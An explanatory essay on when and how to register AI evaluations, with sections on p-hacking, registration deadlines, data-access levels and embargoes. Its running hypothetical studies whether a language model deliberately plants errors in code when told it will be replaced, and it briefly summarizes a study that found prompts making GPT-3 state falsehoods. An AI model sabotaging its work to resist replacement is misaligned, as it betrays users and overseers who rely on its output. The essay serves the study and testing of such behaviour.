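# When to register AI evaluations and vulnerability studies, and how to keep the registration under embargo

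## What a registration records and what its date can prove

A registration, also called a preregistration, is a dated, read-only record of a study's questions, methods and analysis that researchers make before they know the results. It lets readers tell predictions from explanations devised afterwards. Medical researchers began registering clinical trials in the 1960s, many psychologists adopted the practice in the 2010s, and some AI researchers now register tests of language models.

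In a hypothetical case, a team tests whether a language model plants errors in the code it writes when its instructions mention that a newer model will replace it. The team writes 11 prompt settings, which differ in wording and in how much randomness the model uses, and compares the error rate under each with the rate under a neutral prompt. Ten comparisons show no significant difference. One is significant at the 5% level, a result that a harmless model would produce by chance one time in twenty. The team reports only that comparison, in a paper that contains no false statements.

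Suppose the model has no such tendency. Each comparison then has a 5% chance of a false positive (an apparent effect where none exists). If the eleven comparisons are independent, the chance that none of them gives a false positive is 0.95¹¹, or about 57%. The chance of at least one is therefore about 43%, while readers of the paper will assume it is 5%. Results from prompts put to the same model usually aren't independent, which changes the 43% figure, but it can't fall below 5% or rise above 55% (eleven times 5%).

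The trick works even better for a team that would rather find nothing. Suppose the model does plant errors, and each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting this. If the team runs eleven independent comparisons, the chance that at least one misses the problem is 1 − 0.8¹¹, or about 91%, and the team can report that one as a reassuring result.

These calculations account only for chance, but prompts also change what models do, sometimes a lot. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested language models for anchoring, the pull of a number just seen on the next estimate, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have chosen a combination to support almost any conclusion. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking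 by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that rerunning the same setting on the same model can give the same answer again, so repeating the chosen experiment is not a safeguard.

The reader doesn't know how many tests were run. As Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Preregistration Revolution*, a result that clears the 5% bar means something very different if it came from the only test than if it came from one of 20, 200 or 2,000. If the invented team had a dated plan that named setting four and the paper reported setting eleven, a reader could compare the two and see the switch. If the plan listed all eleven settings, the reader would expect eleven results and some correction for their number. The simplest one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by eleven, so each comparison has to pass at about 0.45%, and the chance of any false positive drops back to 5%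 or less.

A plan that promises only to "test several prompts" can't reveal a deviation, because nothing in the paper could contradict it. Vague plans are common, according to *Big little lies*, a catalogue of ways researchers manufacture significant results. Some authors also change their analyses without saying so, and a few write the plan after running the study.

Registration probably makes research more reliable, but the evidence is not conclusive. Nosek and colleagues cite a sharp fall in the rate of positive results among clinical trials once researchers had to register their primary outcomes, but they concede that most of the support is correlational. Nearly a decade later, Vaccaro cites the same type of evidence, reporting that registered studies find smaller effects and more null results. Registration could explain this pattern, but some of it would also appear if careful researchers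 are the ones who register. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues do not require registration.

### Registrations and their relatives

A registry is a third-party service that stores registrations and vouches for their dates. ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, does this for medicine, and OSF Registries, run by the non-profit Center for Open Science, takes studies from any field. Nobody can edit or delete a registration on OSF, according to the service's *Registration and Preregistration FAQ’s*. The authors can withdraw it, but a stub with basic details remains. *Preregistration Essentials*, by Haber, Mellor and colleagues, defines a preregistration as a plan stored in a registry, but AI papers use the word more loosely.

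Within a study, an analysis is confirmatory if the researchers fixed it before they saw the outcomes and exploratory if they chose it afterwards. Both are legitimate, but the data that suggested an idea can't also be used to test it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, explored one part of its data, froze a list of claims with the expected result for each, and only then scored the part it had set aside. One effect measured +0.22 in the exploratory part but −0.01 in the other, and the paper marks that claim as failed. Without the frozen list, the researchers could have dropped the claim and no reader would have known.

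A pilot run is a trial run that helps researchers develop a study, and its results do not count as the study's evidence. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), which looks for intermediate values inside language models, labels every analysis as preregistered, exploratory, post hoc or pilot. It uses "exploratory" more strictly than most people do, for analyses where the researchers had written the decision rule into code before they had the data but had not frozen a formal plan.

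Authors should date, state and explain any deviation from the registered plan. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of models that reply in the user's own variety of English, lists each of its deviations. For example, it used 287 requests instead of 300 and estimated its error bars by a simpler method than planned. The authors also calculated error bars using the planned grouping by task, and all ten of the paper's main contrasts stayed above zero.

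A pre-analysis plan sets out the comparisons, exclusions and statistical tests a study will use. It can form part of a registration, but it is not one by itself, because it may sit on somebody's laptop with no date that an outsider should trust. *TOP 2025*, the revised transparency guidelines for journals and funders (Grant, Corker and colleagues, 2026), treats the study registration, the study protocol and the analysis plan as separate outputs. *Consistent and precise description of research outputs could improve implementation* explains that the guidelines dropped the word "preregistration" because people had come to use it for different documents written at different times.

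A prediction also differs from an analysis plan, and only a fixed analysis limits false positives. Ledgerwood (2018), in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, criticizes writers on the subject for conflating the two. If the invented team had registered only the prediction that the model would plant more errors, it could have counted a result in any of the eleven settings as a success.

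In a Registered Report, a journal's reviewers judge the question and methods before the research begins, and the journal promises to publish the results, whatever they are, if the authors follow their plan. A registration alone involves no such review. A model card is the document a developer publishes with a finished model, covering its intended uses, limits and test scores. Developers write it after seeing the results, so a model card can give every score correctly but omit how many settings the developer tried.

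### What the date proves

A registration's timestamp proves that the plan existed by the stated date. It does not prove that the researchers did not yet know the outcomes, or that they did not drop a rival plan without disclosing it, although people tend to treat it as proof of all three.

A registration's date is only as reliable as the registry that records it. Several AI papers from October 2026 instead describe plans frozen in the authors' own files. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), for example, points to records in its authors' repository. *Answering in the User's Variety* says its plan was frozen at 02:51 Hong Kong time on 1 October 2026 and prints a short digital fingerprint of the file. Once the paper is published, the fingerprint makes any later change to the file detectable, but it does not show that the file existed at 02:51 unless somebody outside the team received it then.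 Yamada (2018), in *How to Crack Pre-registration*, notes that anyone can forge a file's date by resetting the computer's clock. Nothing suggests that these authors did so, but readers have only a team's word for a date it recorded itself.

It is much harder to establish whether the researchers already knew the outcomes when they registered. Yamada describes a practice he calls PARKing (preregistering after the results are known), in which researchers run an experiment, see that it worked, register a plan for it, and then present the results as if they came later. The registry's timestamp is genuine. Yamada thinks journals and reviewers cannot detect the fraud, and *Campbell’s Law Explains the Replication Crisis* also predicts that it will be easy to conceal.

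Honest researchers can drift into a milder version of this. Vaccaro imagines one who tries fifteen prompts and registers the one that gave the expected pattern. If the researcher then runs that prompt on new test items, a pattern that was pure luck will recur only about one time in twenty. But if the pattern comes from a real quirk of that prompt, the study will confirm it, and readers may mistake it for a general fact about the model, even though the other fourteen prompts failed to show it.

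The available remedy is disclosure. Vaccaro's template for registrations asks how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand, and it requires them to attest that data collection has not begun. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of what models should do when their sources conflict, includes a more specific statement. The researchers amended a frozen plan after they found a measurement flaw in earlier tests, and they state that by then they had read no answer, score or output file from the new test, only build statistics and the progress of the job. A reader can therefore tell exactly what would have to be false for the plan to be tainted. Readers must still take such a statement on trust, and Vaccaro grants that a dishonest researcher can lie, but she argues, fairly, that lying on record is riskier than saying nothing.

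A registration with an honest date can still mislead if the team also registered rival plans. Suppose the invented team files eleven registrations, one for each prompt setting, before the first run. It then runs all eleven studies and publishes only the one that found something. The published plan was registered before anyone knew the outcomes, and the paper follows it exactly, but the chance of a false positive is 43% again. Yamada calls this overissuing, and notes that editors and reviewers will struggle to spot it if they cannot see everything a researcher has registered.

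So protection against dropped plans has to come from the registry as a whole, which must let a reader find the other ten. In 2017, Nosek and colleagues refused to call AsPredicted, a popular service for time-stamping plans, a registry because its users could then keep completed forms private forever and show only the plans that had worked out.

A registration also reveals omissions only if someone compares it with the published paper. Nosek and colleagues cite a sample of registered studies in which 40% of the published papers left out at least one experimental condition and 70% left out at least one outcome variable. The papers omitted null effects far more often than significant ones. The guidelines that Grant and colleagues describe have an independent party compare the registration, the protocol and the analysis plan with the final report. This check catches omissions from the plan the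 authors cite, but it won't catch a plan they never mention.

### The trouble with a public plan

These are all reasons to publish the plan immediately and in full. The Center for Open Science says that a preregistration "loses nearly all its value if it cannot be read by others". Under Vaccaro's template, researchers therefore provide the full text of the prompts, the exact model version, and the instructions for any second model that does the grading.

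Some studies have to keep that information secret, and a plan that commits researchers more precisely also reveals more of it. The prompts of an AI evaluation may be its test questions. Attackers who read a plan to test whether a particular flaw lets them into a particular product would learn where to look before anyone has fixed it. A team that tests a model before its release, under a confidentiality agreement, may not be free to disclose that the model exists.

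Many evaluations depend on a held-out set, test questions that the evaluators keep from developers and out of training data so that a score measures ability and not prior exposure. If the questions appear in a public registration, later models may train on them and could then score well from memory.

The usual compromise is an embargo, which fixes the registration's date now but delays publication of its content, within limits that the registry sets. Embargoes long reassured researchers who feared that competitors would steal their ideas. In *Looking Back on the Prereg Challenge and Forward To More Credible Research* (2019), the Center for Open Science recalls having to answer this worry. Evaluators, however, need embargoes because early publication could ruin the test, help an attacker or break a contract.

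## Registering before data collection, when a new run costs cents

A plan embargoed for a year must meet the same registration deadline as a public one. Clinical trials have two registration deadlines, up to three weeks apart. That gap is often harmless in medicine, but a team testing a language model can run thousands of experiments in that time.

The stricter deadline comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which sets standards for medical journals. According to ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*, journals should consider a trial for publication only if its authors registered it by the time the first patient consented to enroll. A trial counts as registered on the day the authors first submitted the record, even if the registry posted it later. Approval from an ethics committee does not replace registration. Editors should rarely make exceptions. When they do,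 the authors must say when they registered and why they were late, and the editors should publish their reasons for allowing the exception.

US law is more lenient. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) gives whoever is responsible for a trial 21 calendar days after the first person enrolls to register it. The National Library of Medicine explains that enrolling means agreeing to take part after giving informed consent, so people who have only been screened usually don't count. Both deadlines therefore depend on when the first person enrolls. The University of Louisville's *Clinical Trials Registration* page lists both for its researchers. If they registered on day 20, they would obey the law, but journals that follow ICMJE could still refuse the paper.

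The law lets a team treat patients for three weeks before it registers what the trial will measure. This hardly matters for a cancer drug judged on five-year survival, because three weeks of data reveal almost nothing about the result. But if patients in a painkiller trial report their pain within hours and the doctors know who got which pill, the team could look at dozens of outcomes, notice that the drug improves sleep but not pain, and register sleep as the primary outcome. Readers care whether the team could have learned the outcomes before it wrote the plan, and enrollment is only a proxy for that.

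ICMJE says that registering a trial when the manuscript goes to a journal serves none of the purposes of registration, which include preventing selective reporting and sparing others from duplicating the work. When its policy began, ICMJE required trials starting on or after July 1, 2005 to register before enrolling the first patient, but it accepted late registration for older trials. ClinicalTrials.gov held 13,153 trials before the policy and 22,714 one month after it took effect. *Clinical trial registration* presents this increase as a sign that researchers had embraced registration. Many of the 9,561 new records probably described trials already under way, so the increase is good evidence that journals can make researchers register but poor evidence that researchers register on time.

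ICMJE also rejects registrations that the public can't read, including those for medical devices whose details are kept in a "lock box" until regulators approve the product. Its rules can therefore help decide when to register an embargoed study, but they don't allow the embargo.

### The first participant in an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation has no patient whose consent could mark the start of the study, so someone has to choose another point. The invented team from earlier wants to know whether a model plants errors in its code when its instructions mention a replacement. The team writes practice tasks, tries out prompts on them, and later runs a final set of coding tasks that will count as its evidence.

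The strictest deadline would be the first prompt anyone tries. A team that registers before then can't have learned anything from the model, but it also can't know whether the model writes code in a form that the scoring program can read, or whether the tasks are far too easy. It will register a plan full of guesses and depart from it almost immediately. Few researchers studying a popular model could honestly claim to have met the deadline, since they may have been using the model for months. Medicine doesn't go this far. Screening a patient doesn't trigger the registration deadline, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016) exempts small trials that only check whether a device is feasible.

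Registering before the first scored pilot run is more reasonable. At that point the team may know that the model answers in the right format, but it has not measured whether the replacement message changes the error rate. Readers can later see how the pilots altered the plan. But researchers run pilots to alter the plan, so nearly every study would have deviations to explain. This deadline is defensible when a lot depends on the result, but too demanding as a minimum for everyone.

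The first run on the final items is the closest equivalent to a patient's consent, because it produces the first results that count as evidence. Pilots can come earlier if the team reports them and runs them on different items. Reusing items can raise the chance of a false positive. Suppose the model has no tendency to plant errors, the eleven prompt settings behave independently, and the team registers whichever setting looked worst in the pilot. If the final items are all new, the registered test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the pilot used every final item and the model gives the same answers to repeated items, the chance is 43%, the same as if the team had never registered. If the pilot used a fifth of the final items, the chance is about 16% for a one-sided test, because the final test also counts the lucky results that led the team to pick that setting.

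This deadline doesn't work for a public benchmark, because other people have already run its items on dozens of models. Only the new model's results are unknown, so the deadline has to be the first run on that model. Taken literally, though, this rule would forbid any pilot on the new model, which is how a team finds formatting problems. It would also let a team that writes its own items try them on five similar models, drop every item that shows no effect, and register the rest. If the new model behaves like the other five, the team can partly predict the result before it registers.

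At a minimum, a team should register before it runs the final items on the model under test. This applies to any prompt or setting, even if no one plans to score the answers. A team that has tried its own new items on other models should say which models it used and which items it removed. It can then treat its earlier runs as a pilot.

### What the plan has to pin down

Registering on time achieves little if the plan leaves the important choices open. Vaccaro lists about thirty such choices for experiments with AI agents. Some are obvious, like the model and the prompt's wording. Others are easy to miss, such as how many words of reasoning each condition allows, whether the agent keeps its memory between trials, where in the prompt an instruction sits, and how often the software retries a failed response.

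Vaccaro argues that experiments with AI agents are risky because they are both cheap and open-ended. Psychologists also have many choices in designing an experiment, but each new version means recruiting and paying people. Standard AI benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed test sets and metrics leave researchers fewer choices.

Her anchoring simulation shows how quickly the choices multiply. She combined nine models from three families (Gemini, OpenAI and Llama) with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for handling outliers, which gave 2,430 combinations. For each one, she computed an index on which zero means the anchor had no effect. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0.

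Half of those results required no new data, because both outlier rules apply to the same answers. A team that registered everything except its outlier rule could calculate the result both ways and keep the one it preferred. Checks across several models also offer less protection than they appear to. A team that reports an effect "in all three models" could have tested nine and shown readers only one of the 84 possible trios.

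Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether anchoring in language models is real. The spread mixes chance with real differences between models and questions, so we can't infer from it how many published findings are wrong. It also doesn't measure how many researchers search for the combination they want.

The template she proposes turns these choices into fields that researchers fill in before they collect data. They name the exact model version, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview", where many papers would just say GPT-4. If they reach the model over the internet, they add the date of access, because a company can change how a model behaves without changing its name. If the model's weights are public, they give a digital fingerprint of the exact file. They copy prompts word for word, since even a change in formatting can shift the answers.

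The template also includes a question about how refusals will be handled, which can change the result. Suppose the invented team's model refuses 20 of 100 tasks and plants errors in 8 of the 80 programs it writes. The error rate is 10% if the team leaves the refusals out, 8% if it counts them as harmless, and 28% if it counts them as failures. A team could defend any of these rules, so it needs to choose one before it knows what rate each will produce.

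Researchers who plan to check their result across several prompts or models must list them all beforehand and report the results for every one. Vaccaro points out that results from three models named in advance are much better evidence than results from the three that worked after six were tried.

A plan can also set different steps for different results. In Vaccaro's example, researchers commit to adding 500 tokens of context (a token is a word or part of a word) if accuracy in the pilot falls below 20%, and to switching to harder items from a backup set if it rises above 90%. Researchers must write these rules in advance, as she says, but what triggers them also matters. Her rules depend on how hard the task is, which need not favor either answer to the research question. Suppose the invented team instead registered the rule "if we find no difference, we will try the next prompt". Even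 if the team followed this rule exactly, two independent tries at the 5% level would give a false positive 9.75% of the time, and eleven would give the same 43% as before. A rule that depends on the effect itself needs a correction for the number of tries.

### Why register a one-dollar experiment?

Horton and colleagues, who used language models as simulated economic agents in a 2023 paper, doubt that registration is worth the trouble. According to Vaccaro, they argue that registration works for traditional experiments because the expense of running one keeps researchers from searching through many versions. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be".

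Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary. If money no longer limits how much researchers search, something else must, and registration can serve as that limit. She compares it with systematic reviews, which pool the results of existing studies. Reanalyzing published studies costs almost nothing and can go on forever, yet researchers widely endorse registries for such reviews because reviewers have so much freedom in choosing which studies and outcomes to include.

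She is right that cheap experiments give readers more reason to worry, but registration may not help, because it only restrains a search that happens after the plan is filed. At Horton's price of a dollar a try, a researcher could collect the 1,215 sets of answers behind the anchoring simulation for $1,215 in about ten hours, choose a favorite that evening, and register it the next morning as a prediction. The researcher would have to hide only a day's work, whereas running a clinical trial before registering it would mean hiding years of work and hundreds of patients.

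Vaccaro's answer is the pilot history that her template requires, backed by shared code and raw outputs, but a dishonest researcher can leave inconvenient runs out of the archive. Runs would be harder to remove from a usage record kept by the company that runs the model, but no such record exists when researchers run a downloaded model on their own computers. Researchers can instead make an early look impossible by registering while a gatekeeper still holds the data or before anyone outside the developer can run the model.

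Vaccaro supplies most of a better reply to Horton while answering a different objection, that any single registered setting is arbitrary. Researchers can register a whole set of models, prompts and parameters, along with a rule for combining the results. This would be prohibitively expensive with human participants, but it is cheap at a dollar a run. The invented team could register all eleven settings on three models, promise to report the average and the worst case, and spend $33. A team that had peeked beforehand would gain much less, since its favorite setting would be one of 33 published results. It could still choose a flattering set of 33, so the list should include the obvious models and prompts that a skeptical reader would ask for. Horton leaves out that the low price that lets researchers search in secret also lets them publish the whole search.

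Vaccaro argues that publishing the code for skeptics to rerun is not enough, because a rerun confirms the result for the setting in the paper but gives no information about settings the authors tried and dropped. A skeptic could test other settings, but reviewers have deadlines and would have to pay for the runs. Asking the authors makes more sense because they already know what they tried.

### Registering before the pilots

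Vaccaro expects researchers to run pilots, disclose them, and then register, whereas *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, puts registration before any data collection, including pilots. Its protocol divides an AI evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, data analysis, and conclusions. Registration is the last step of the project plan. Pilots are optional and belong to the data collection phase, where the team tries out a small, representative part of the evaluation, adjusts the protocol if needed, and documents every change. At the end, the team files a final report alongside the original plan and explains where the two differ.

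Carro and colleagues note that several guides already recommend registration for AI evaluations, and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said in 2024 that it uses registration to work faster while maintaining quality. The protocol adds practical detail on how to register, which these sources mostly lack.

Carro and colleagues allow the plan to be public or private, and to be stored in either a time-stamped repository or a version control system, the software that programmers use to track changes to files. If the team controls that system, readers again have only the team's word for the date. They also leave open who should receive and manage the registrations, and what to do about proprietary or hazardous information.

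Outside review of a public plan makes it harder to run a study first and register it afterwards. If reviewers require even small changes, the finished study will no longer match the approved plan. This is a serious obstacle when the study took six months, but a researcher whose study took an afternoon can make the changes and run it again, already knowing roughly what the results will be. If the plan is private and nobody reviews it, there is no such obstacle.

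The protocol's treatment of later changes is more worrying. After collecting the full data, the team explores it for unexpected patterns. It may then revise the analysis plan or the rules for excluding data before running the planned analysis, provided it records the reasons. Carro and colleagues consider deviations entirely acceptable if the team can explain them clearly, but an explanation doesn't undo the effect of having seen the data. Suppose the invented team notices that three of its tasks produced no errors, finds a respectable reason to exclude them, and records it. Readers are much better off knowing this, but the 5% false-positive rate no longer applies, so the revised analysis is exploratory however good the reason.

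The team could solve most of this by first running the registered analysis exactly as written. It could then explore as much as it liked and report the revised analysis alongside the original, so that readers can see how much the exclusions matter.

One of the protocol's worked examples shows why the date of a success criterion matters. Carro and colleagues reconstruct a plan for a 2023 study by Casper and colleagues, who trained a program to find prompts that make GPT-3, an older language model, state falsehoods. The reconstructed plan counts the attack as a success if more than 70% of the model's statements are false, compared with an ordinary rate of about 30%. The study found 74%. Nobody had publicly registered the study, so a reader can't tell whether the 70% threshold was set before or after the result was known.

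That study also shows why a numerical threshold alone is not enough. The 74% came from prompts developed with the help of human judgments about what was true. When the researchers used ChatGPT's judgments instead, the rate was 76%, even though the statements showed no apparent tendency to be untrue and were mostly toxic text or code-like nonsense. Because both rates meet the threshold, a registered plan would also have had to specify whose judgments counted.

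Vaccaro registers after the pilots and Carro and colleagues register before them, but an evaluator can do both, because filing a second registration takes little extra work. A team can file a short plan before its first scored pilot run, revise it in light of the pilots, and file the final version before it runs the final items. Carro and colleagues describe something similar for teams that work in quick cycles, with a light first pass through the planning phases followed by a full one. Filing both versions gives readers a record of what the team expected at the start and a fixed plan for the confirmatory analysis. Readers can also check the pilot history against the changes between the two documents.

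Registration takes time, and few AI researchers have volunteered to do it so far. *Reproducibility* describes the 2020 and 2021 workshops for preregistered research at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, as small initiatives with few submissions. It also cites evidence from other fields that registration can make projects longer and more stressful, although the researchers who tried it recommend it overall. Carro and colleagues advise against using their protocol for purely exploratory work, very rushed evaluations, and routine tests whose methods and criteria are already standard. The exemption for rushed work is awkward because evaluators may have only days with a model before its release, and a developer's decision may depend on what they find. A one-page plan with the model version, the items, the main measure and the rule for refusals would take an hour to write and would still rule out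 the worst kinds of switching.

If a team registers its prompt and settings but publishes only a score, readers can't tell whether it kept to the plan. Published results rarely include the settings. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce the score, such as how much randomness the model used. Their system leaves pilot runs and promises made before a run to registries, because evaluators seldom publish any trace of them.

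## Registering when the outcomes already exist

When results already exist, the registration deadline moves from data collection to outcome access, the moment when anyone designing the analysis learns something about the results, whether from a data file, a published average or a casual remark. Both deadlines serve the same purpose, which is to have the team register before it knows the results. For example, a team that wants to study the 100,000 scores that Reuel and colleagues collected can't register before data collection, because other people have already run the models, but it can still register before it learns anything about the scores.

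This deadline is harder to check because a researcher can see results on a colleague's screen without creating any record, whereas running a model generates billing records and logs. The rules for existing data therefore rely heavily on what researchers declare they have seen.

Suppose a university ran a version of the invented team's study last month. It gave a model 200 coding tasks, 100 with the message about a replacement and 100 with a neutral message, and stored the 200 programs the model wrote. The invented team wants to use these programs to find out whether the replacement message makes the model plant more errors.

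### Two scales of prior knowledge

The Center for Open Science sorts studies into four categories according to the state of the data on the day the researchers submit their plan:

- Before collection: the data "have not yet been collected, created, or realized", and the researchers certify that they don't exist.
- Before any human observation: the data exist, but nobody anywhere has measured, observed or reported them. Museum specimens that no one has measured are an example. The researchers certify this and explain how it can be true.
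- Before access: other people may have seen the data, but the researchers and their collaborators have not. They say who has, and argue that this doesn't compromise the plan.
- Before analysis: the researchers have the data but have run no analysis related to the plan. Calculating a summary statistic counts as an analysis. They also describe what anyone else has done with the data.

Even if nobody has opened the university's 200 programs, automatic grading makes it doubtful that the team can claim the second category. The definition excludes data that "anyone" has quantified, and it isn't clear whether a grading script counts as anyone. The team should assume that it does, because once the script has run, the error rate is in a file that somebody could easily open.

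PCI Registered Reports, a platform that reviews study plans independently of any journal, uses a finer scale. Authors pick a level from 1 to 6, and the platform prints it beside the abstract of the finished paper. Level 0 is for studies the platform won't consider. *Practical routes to preregistration* (Binney, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the definitions of Levels 1 to 6. The table below paraphrases them, and its right-hand column applies each level to the invented team.

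| Level | What the authors declare | The invented team |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No part of the data exists, and none will until reviewers accept the plan | Nobody has run the model on the final tasks |
| 5 | All the data exist, but the authors can't get at them | The university holds the programs and has released none |
| 4 | At least some data exist and the authors could get them, but they have accessed no part | The programs are in a public archive and the team hasn't downloaded them |
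| 3 | The authors have accessed at least some data but observed no part | The team has downloaded the archive and not opened it |
| 2 | The authors have observed some data, but not enough of the key variables to answer the question | The team has read some programs without knowing which message produced them |
| 1 | The authors have seen enough to answer the question, but have run none of the registered analyses | The team has read every program beside its message but hasn't counted the errors |
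| 0 | The authors already know the outcomes | The team has counted the errors under each message |

The two scales don't line up exactly. "Before access" covers Levels 5 and 4, and "before analysis" covers Levels 3, 2 and 1. "Before any human observation" has no counterpart, because PCI Registered Reports asks only what the authors have seen. Asking whether anyone else has seen the outcomes is useful for AI evaluations, because results spread quickly through group chats and social media.

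Evaluators who cite a level should also say which wording they mean. In its main text, PCI Registered Reports requires authors at Level 2 to certify that they have not observed the key variables. In the wording that Binney and colleagues print, authors certify only that they have not observed those variables "sufficiently" to answer the question. A team that has graded ten of the 200 programs fails the first wording but probably meets the second.

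At Level 5 the authors can prove that they haven't seen the data, usually because a gatekeeper holds it, whereas at Level 4 readers have only the authors' word. Binney and colleagues note that the name Registered Report could be reserved for Levels 5 and 6, because only at those levels can readers be certain that the plan was written before the authors saw the data.

At Levels 1 and 2, authors usually have to take extra precautions, such as a stricter threshold for significance, an analyst who doesn't know which group is which, or a multiverse analysis, which reports the results of every defensible version of the analysis. If parts of a study are at different levels, the whole article gets the lowest one. Pilot data don't count towards the level.

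Authors whose data collection can't wait may begin before reviewers accept the plan, but the study then drops from Level 6 to Level 3 or below. Binney and colleagues point out that it drops only to Level 4 or 5 if the authors keep away from the data until collection ends. Their advice is for studies of patients with brain injuries, which can take years. A model can finish 200 tasks before a reviewer reads the plan, so an evaluator who starts early should send the output straight to someone else.

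According to *Our workflow for Registered Reports submissions*, the journal EBT will accept a complete plan at Level 0 before the authors write up their results, but it won't call the article a Registered Report. Authors must also declare in their cover letter how much of the data they have seen and analyzed. This seems sensible as long as nobody calls the findings confirmatory, because a plan written by people who already know the results can still stop them from changing their methods later.

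### Items, averages, rumors and authorship

Most evaluators will know something about the results but not everything. Which analyses they can still call confirmatory depends on whether what they know is relevant to the question they register.

Reading the test items does little harm to a registration if the evaluator has seen no answers or scores. The invented team could read all 200 tasks, exclude the ones with ambiguous instructions, and register a fully confirmatory comparison of the two messages. Having read the items matters more if the team wants to test whether the model plants more errors in long tasks than in short ones. Task length is then a key variable, and PCI Registered Reports would put the team at Level 2 because it has seen the task lengths but not the results. The analysis can still be confirmatory if the team has no idea how the model did on either long or short tasks.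 An evaluator who uses the model every day may have a fairly good idea, and should disclose that.

A team that has seen only a leaderboard average can still register some confirmatory tests but not others. Suppose the university announces that 16 of the 200 programs, or 8%, contain planted errors. The team can no longer register a test of whether the model plants errors in more than 5% of its programs, because it has already seen the result. But it still doesn't know how the errors divide between the two messages. All 16 might have followed the replacement message, or none. The team can therefore register a confirmatory comparison of the two messages using Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two such groups. The test calculates the probability of each split with the total number of errors held fixed, so knowing only the total gives the team no way to push the false-positive rate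 above 5%.

If the university had announced one error in 200, the team would know that the two groups differ by exactly one percentage point and would have nothing left to test. The Center for Open Science warns that even a simple summary can influence a researcher's choice of test and comparison. The safest course is to quote the average in the registration, so that readers can work out what the team could have learned from it.

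Hearing a colleague's remark can be worse than seeing an average, because people tend to pass on the conclusion. If someone at the university says that "the model failed", meaning that it planted more errors after the replacement message, the team learns the direction of the effect and probably whether it was significant. Even if the team learns only the direction, and then registers a one-sided test in that direction at the 5% level, its actual false-positive rate is 10%. According to PCI Registered Reports, authors who begin to discover even the likely conclusions risk dropping to Level 0.

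The team should write down what the colleague said and when, and treat any question the remark could answer as exploratory on these 200 programs. It can usually then write new tasks, register, and run the model again for a few dollars. If the developer has withdrawn the model, the team can no longer run a confirmatory test of that question. It could still register a question that the remark doesn't bear on, such as whether planted errors are more common in one programming language than in another.

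People who write the test items can still register a confirmatory test of how a model performs on them, provided they haven't tried the items on that model or chosen them by watching what similar models got wrong. Knowing the correct answers doesn't reveal what the model will answer. Registration doesn't show that the items are a fair sample of coding tasks, though, because an author who expects a model to fail can write tasks that make failure more likely.

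If the item writers also build the system under test, they know the answers it is supposed to produce and may build them in without meaning to. Scores on those items are not confirmatory, whatever the writers register. A confirmatory test needs new items written by someone else.

### Keeping the outcomes out of reach

All these judgments depend on researchers knowing what they have seen and admitting it. Several safeguards reduce that dependence by controlling who can see the outcomes.

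The most useful safeguard is a data custodian, someone outside the team who holds the outcomes until the team has registered. If the university agrees to release nothing until it receives a link to a registration, the team moves from Level 4 to Level 5, and readers can ask the university to confirm the arrangement. Organizers of machine-learning competitions have long done something similar by publishing training data and withholding the correct answers for the test examples. The custodian shouldn't be the team's supervisor or anyone else who gains from a positive result, and must not hint at the outcomes, because even telling the team that it will "like what it sees" reveals the direction of the effect.

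An access log records who opened which file and when. If the log shows that nobody on the team opened the results before the registration date, readers don't have to rely on the team's word that nobody did. The custodian should keep the log, because people who can edit it can delete the records of their own access. Logging should start when the files are created. Even then, the log won't show whether someone learned the results from a copy, a screenshot or a conversation. Evaluators with more resources can block access by running the whole test inside a secure enclave, which is a sealed computing environment.

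Teams that already have the data can split them and save one part for the registered test, as *Strangers to Themselves* did. The Center for Open Science advises choosing that part at random. Splitting also makes a one-sided test legitimate, because the team learned the direction of the effect from different data. But the smaller sample makes the result less precise. With accuracy near 50%, going from 200 yes-or-no items to 100 raises the standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation in the score) from about 3.5 percentage points to 5. A team should also keep related items together when it splits the data. If the university made 200 tasks by changing the variable names in 20 originals, a random split would put near copies of the same task in both halves, and any chance pattern in the first half would recur in the second.

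The team can also have someone else plan or run the analysis. The Center for Open Science says that researchers who know earlier results from the same participants can ask a colleague who has seen no summary results to write the plan from a list of the variables alone. PCI Registered Reports' *Guide for Recommenders* allows a blinded analyst to replace an exact analysis plan if the authors describe the blinding in reproducible detail and it is robust enough to work.

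The neatest arrangement for the invented team combines these ideas. The university shuffles the column that says which message each program followed and sends the team the scrambled file. The team uses it to write the analysis code, find formatting problems, and see how often the model refused or wrote something unreadable. It can't learn whether the message mattered, because the labels are random. The team then registers the finished code, and the university runs it once on the real file and returns the full output. The team can still count the total errors in the scrambled file, so the plan can't include a confirmatory test of the overall rate. The university should also read any error message before passing it on, since a program that crashes can print the rows it was working on.

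### How a leaderboard leaks its answers

Running the code only once matters because every score reveals something about the test set, even if nobody outside ever sees an item.

A team could submit 100 sets of coin-flip answers to the public leaderboard of a secret test with 200 yes-or-no items. Each set would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The best of 100 independent sets is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the top score would be about 59%. If the team reported only that score, it would look impressive, because a single set of guesses scores 59% or more less than 1% of the time, but guessing would still average 50% on new items.

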